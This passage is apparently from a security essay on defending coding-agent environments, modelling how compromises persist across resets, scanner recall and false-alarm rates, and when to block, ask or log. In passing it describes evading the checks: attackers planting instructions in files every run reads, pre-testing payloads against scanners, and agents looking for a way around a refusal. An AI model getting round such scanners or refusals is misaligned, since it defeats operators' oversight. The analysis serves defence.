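The backup script from the section on rules shows how the steps support each other. The script parses, and the scan flags its shell command and its upload. Suppose the reviewer approves the request without noticing that someone has changed the upload address. If the container can reach only the company's server, the upload fails, the script crashes and the harness exports nothing.

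Maloyan puts the total overhead at 0.3 to 0.8 seconds per command with a cold start, including 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to start the container. A pre-warmed pool cuts the start time to about 0.05 seconds. Running the full procedure for every command in a 200-command task would add 60 to 160 seconds with cold starts, or 30 to 70 seconds with a pool, plus any time spent waiting for a person. Because coding commands depend on earlier ones, it is usually better to keep one container for the whole task, repeat the first three steps for every command, and carry out the last three steps once.

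Nobody has measured how well Commit Boundary works on its own. It belongs to a larger set of defences that also includes a fixed list of permitted tool calls. The full set reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4% in a benchmark of 847 scenarios. The models in that benchmark, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and nobody had used the full set in production when Maloyan wrote.

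### A model of persistence

Suppose each run has a chance p of being newly compromised, and a compromise lasts until the next reset. If k runs share an environment, the i-th run is clean only if nothing has gone wrong in any of the first i runs, which has probability (1 − p)ⁱ. Averaging this over all k runs and subtracting the result from 1 gives the average share of runs that are compromised:

share = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (kp)

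For p = 0.01, the share is 1% with one run per environment, 5.3% with ten and 37% with a hundred. When kp is small, the share is close to p(k + 1)/2, so halving the number of runs per environment roughly halves the share.

This formula assumes that every reset works. Now suppose the operator resets after every run, but a compromise survives each reset with chance q, for instance in a shared cache. Call the long-run share s. A run is compromised if something new goes wrong, or if nothing new goes wrong but the previous run was compromised and the compromise survived:

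s = p + (1 − p)qs, so s = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

A scanner with recall r stops a fraction r of new compromises, which reduces p to p(1 − r). The table uses p = 0.01 and r = 0.85.

| Runs per environment (k) | Chance of surviving a reset (q) | Compromised share, no scanner | Compromised share, with scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 0 | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0 | 37% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.3% |
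| 1 | 0.9 | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 50% | 13% |

With 100 runs per environment, resetting after every run reduces the share from 37% to 1%, while adding the scanner instead reduces it only to 7.2%. Resets can also fail fairly often with little effect. A compromise that survives half of all resets lasts two runs on average, which raises the share to only about 2%, but one that survives 99% of them lasts about 100 runs.

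Infrequent resets and leaky resets make each other worse. With ten runs per environment and q = 0.9, a compromise lasts for about ten environments, or 100 runs, and the share rises to 49%.

The value p = 0.01 is only an illustration, because nobody has published a reliable rate for ordinary development work. The comparisons between rows are more useful than the percentages.

### Where the assumptions fail

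The model treats surviving a reset as random, but an attacker can make it certain by changing an instruction file that every later run reads. Then q = 1, and the share eventually reaches 100%. The scanner only delays the first infection, from run 100 on average to about run 667. Scanning the file again before each run won't help if the scanner applies the same rules, because the file has already passed them. The operator has to make the file read-only or restore a trusted copy with each reset.

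A compromise can also lie dormant. In the memory tests described earlier, a planted instruction stayed in memory, but agents ignored it in most later tasks. The model would count those tasks as clean, but an operator should treat the memory as compromised until someone restores it.

Attackers adapt, and so do agents that look for a way around a refusal. If a scanner catches each attempt with probability 0.85 and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. An attacker who has tested a payload in advance and found that it passes the scanner needs only one attempt, because the scanner's recall for that payload is zero.

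Recall also depends heavily on the test. A scanner with the 81% miss rate found in the stress test of Claude Code's auto mode would reduce p only from 1% to 0.81%.

The most serious omission is harm within a single run. A program that steals a long-lived key needs to succeed only once, so the relevant figure is the chance of at least one compromise in n runs, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 runs, this is 63% without the scanner and 14% with it. For 1,000 runs, it is 78% even with the scanner. Resetting more often doesn't change these figures, so an operator who is mainly worried about theft should focus on short-lived credentials and outbound controls.

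### Self-cleansing servers

Researchers worked on the same problem for web servers long before coding agents existed. Self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT) assumes that some attacks will succeed. *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface* (Nagarajan and Sood, 2014) describes virtual servers that take turns being online. In its example, five are online while the system restores three others from a clean image. Each server goes offline after a fixed "exposure time", whether or not anyone has noticed an intrusion. In *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)* (2009), Bangalore and Sood reduced this time to less than a minute with little effect on response times.

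Exposure time plays the same part as k in the persistence model. In one of Nagarajan and Sood's experiments, a server rotation that took 44 seconds delayed the attacker by another 166 seconds, because the attacker had to find the new server and restart password guessing. That is a minor obstacle to an automated attack. Nagarajan and Sood also counted the parts of a server that an attacker might use, such as open ports and running processes. The count rose from 1,537 to 1,565 after four hours of normal use and was 1,699 on a server that had run for 32 days, so resets also remove clutter unrelated to an attack.

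SCIT has the same weak point as disposable agent environments. According to *Economics of Resilient Cloud Services* (2016), applications on rotating servers usually have to keep their data in a separate tier, and whatever an attacker writes there can survive the rotation. Faster rotation also needs more spare servers. If preparing a clean server takes five minutes, hourly rotation needs one spare for every 12 servers online, while rotation every five minutes needs one for every server online. Agent sandboxes have an advantage here because they don't have to stay online after the task ends.

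In Dark Reading's *New Intrusion Tolerance Technology Treats Attacks as Inevitable*, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek objected that "attacks take milliseconds, not days" and that SCIT replaces one vulnerable server with another. He is right that an attacker can do harm within one exposure period, but he overlooks the value of removing an intruder who would otherwise stay for weeks. Nagarajan and Sood partly answer the second objection with a version of SCIT that alternates between different web server programs, so that one flaw doesn't expose every server. For agent sandboxes, regularly rebuilding the image is a simpler answer.

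### Scheduled resets and moving attackers

*Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) notes that most earlier intrusion-tolerant systems, including SCIT, restore machines at fixed intervals. The alternative is to reset when a detector raises an alarm. Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, analyses this choice for a system that is normal, under attack or compromised. In each time step, the system comes under attack with probability p_A, and an attack already under way succeeds with probability p_F. A reset repairs a compromised system with probability p_R.

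Kreidl shows that resetting at the first sign of an attack is cheaper than waiting for it to succeed, whatever the costs, if

p_R < p_F / (p_F + p_A)

Suppose attacks begin in 1% of steps and then have a 50% chance of success per step. The threshold for reset reliability is 0.5/0.51, or about 98%, so a reset that works 97% of the time is too unreliable to leave until after the damage.

The result depends on perfect detection, under which Kreidl finds no reason to reset a system that is operating normally. Operators of coding agents have nothing close to that, which is a good argument for resetting after every task, even without an alarm. A journal rejected Kreidl's manuscript in 2010 because the reviewers thought the model too simple. The persistence model above is even simpler, so it's best used only for rough comparisons.

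Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, consider an attacker who moves from machine to machine. Every machine may be infected at some point, but the defenders find infected machines as fast as the attacker infects new ones, so only a limited fraction is infected at once. They prove that the network can still compute correctly if it has enough redundancy.

The persistence model leaves out such movement, because it assumes each compromised run affects at most the next one. The July 2026 message board connected hundreds of agents. Replacing q with R, the average number of later runs that one compromised run infects, accounts for this. If R is below 1, the compromised share is roughly p/(1 − R), provided the result is small. If R is above 1, the compromise spreads faster than resets remove it. Shared services that agents can write to are therefore more dangerous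 than a private leftover file, because one message can reach many runs.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs are bad and that a scanner judges each run once, with the same error rates as the skill detector in the previous section. That detector had a recall of 0.85 and raised 5 false alarms on 60 benign skills. The scanner would flag 10 × 0.85 = 8.5 bad runs and 9,990 × 5/60 ≈ 830 harmless ones. Only about 1% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 93% on the detector's own test set.

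The table applies this calculation to other results from the previous section. Claude Code's rates are for single actions, so its rows are only illustrative.

| Check | Bad runs flagged, of 10 | Harmless runs flagged, of 9,990 | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill detector with static alerts and trial runs | 8.5 | 830 | 1.0% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 9.1 | 5,490 | 0.2% |
| Claude Code, quick filter only | 9.3 | 850 | 1.1% |
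| Claude Code, both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

Claude Code's second stage would miss one more bad run but remove about 810 false alerts. But even a low error rate adds up over a long task. If a harness reviewed 200 harmless commands per task, with an independent 0.4% chance of wrongly refusing each one, 55% of tasks would have at least one false refusal.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about systems that search computer logs for intruders. Its example is a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even if the system detected every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, just two-thirds of its alarms would be right. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be right. The paper also cites studies of industrial plant operators,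 most of whom would have stopped trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false.

The false-positive rate would have to fall from 8.3% to 0.085% for half the alerts in the agent example to be right. That would be hard to achieve by improving the scanner, but an operator can also apply the scanner to a riskier group of runs. Suppose 1,000 of the runs read untrusted material and include eight of the ten bad ones. Scanning only those gives 6.8 true alerts and about 83 false ones, so 7.6% are right. The two bad runs outside the group go unscanned, so lightweight checks should still cover every run.

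Restricting the scan also saves time. Truong-Le and colleagues report that the final stage of the skill detector took an average of 156 seconds per skill. At that speed, 10,000 verdicts would take about 430 hours of model time, excluding the trial runs.

### Blocking, asking or logging

With 830 false alerts for every 8.5 true ones, blocking interrupts about 98 harmless runs for each bad run it stops. This is worthwhile if one bad run does more harm than 98 interruptions. If the agent can rewrite its code in a minute, those interruptions take about an hour and a half of agent time, a small loss compared with losing production credentials. Blocking causes much longer delays if each refusal stops the task until a person returns.

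Sending all the alerts to a person would waste most of the scanner's benefit. Reviewing about 840 alerts at two minutes each would take 28 hours. A reviewer who refused at the same 13.6% rate as the testers in Anthropic's study would stop only 1.2 of the 8.5 bad runs.

It makes more sense to ask people about a few important decisions. According to Hyrax's account of the same study, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes but only 3% of permission prompts. Many of the rejected plans were probably poor solutions, but the difference still suggests that people read a plan more carefully than a long series of commands. Approval at the start of a task is therefore probably worth more than approval of each step. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with auto-review than with manual approval.

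Logging without blocking suits weak warnings, such as insecure code that a reviewer will see before anyone uses it. It doesn't stop an attack, and nobody will read 840 alerts in case eight are real. The log becomes useful when something else points to a particular run, for example when a dummy key turns up outside the sandbox. Logging also lets a team test a new rule before it blocks anything.

When OpenAI trained a model to review code, it accepted slightly lower recall to get fewer false alarms, because people bypass noisy tools. That tradeoff is sensible for advice to busy developers, but the right threshold for automatic blocking depends on what the code can reach. The operator can set a lenient threshold for a run with no credentials and no network access, because it can do little harm outside its own environment. The operator can accept many more false alarms when scanning a step that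 is about to use production credentials.

### Measuring whether the defences work

Scanning and resetting can both fail without anyone noticing, so an operator can't judge them by the number of incidents. The operator can look for failures directly with the following measurements.

| What to measure | How to measure it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest environment | Ask the platform for a list of running environments | Any environment past its time limit |
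| Survival of markers | Leave harmless markers, reset normally and search from a new run | A marker in a place that later runs read |
| State of new environments | Compare file hashes with the approved image before the agent starts | Any unexplained difference |
| Repeated contacts | Compare blocked addresses across environments | Two new environments try the same unknown address |
| Recall | Mix harmless versions of attacks into normal work | Fewer caught than the operator planned for |
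| Misses in real use | Match blocked connections and stolen dummy keys to scan results | A harmful run that the scanner passed |
| Unscanned code | Compare hashes of executed files with the scan log | Any file without a result |
| Human attention | Include a few harmless test requests that look dangerous | Reviewers approve them |

Two environments may contact the same address because something survived a reset, or because both agents read the same malicious page. Either way, the operator should investigate before starting more runs.

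The marker test gives a rough value for q. If no marker survives in 30 independent tests, q is probably below 10%, and in the model above a q of 10% would raise the compromised share only from 1% to 1.1%. But this average applies only to accidental survival. An attacker will choose a place that survives every reset, so the test fails if a single marker survives in an instruction file that every run reads, even if the other 29 disappear.

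Estimating recall takes more tests. If a scanner catches 85 of 100 planted cases, its true recall on such cases is probably between 77% and 91%. Checking a random sample of real runs is much less efficient than planting cases. In the example with 10,000 runs, the scanner would miss an average of 1.5 bad runs and pass about 9,160 runs, so a reviewer who examined 500 of those it passed would have about an 8% chance of finding a miss. OpenAI similarly tested auto-review on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained too few examples of rare dangers.

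The operator should also record how long each check takes and how often people turn the scanner off. If the scanner catches 85% of the bad runs it checks but developers disable it for 30% of all bad runs, its effective recall is 0.85 × 0.7, or about 60%. It will be lower still if they disable it mainly for the unusual tasks that raise the most alerts.
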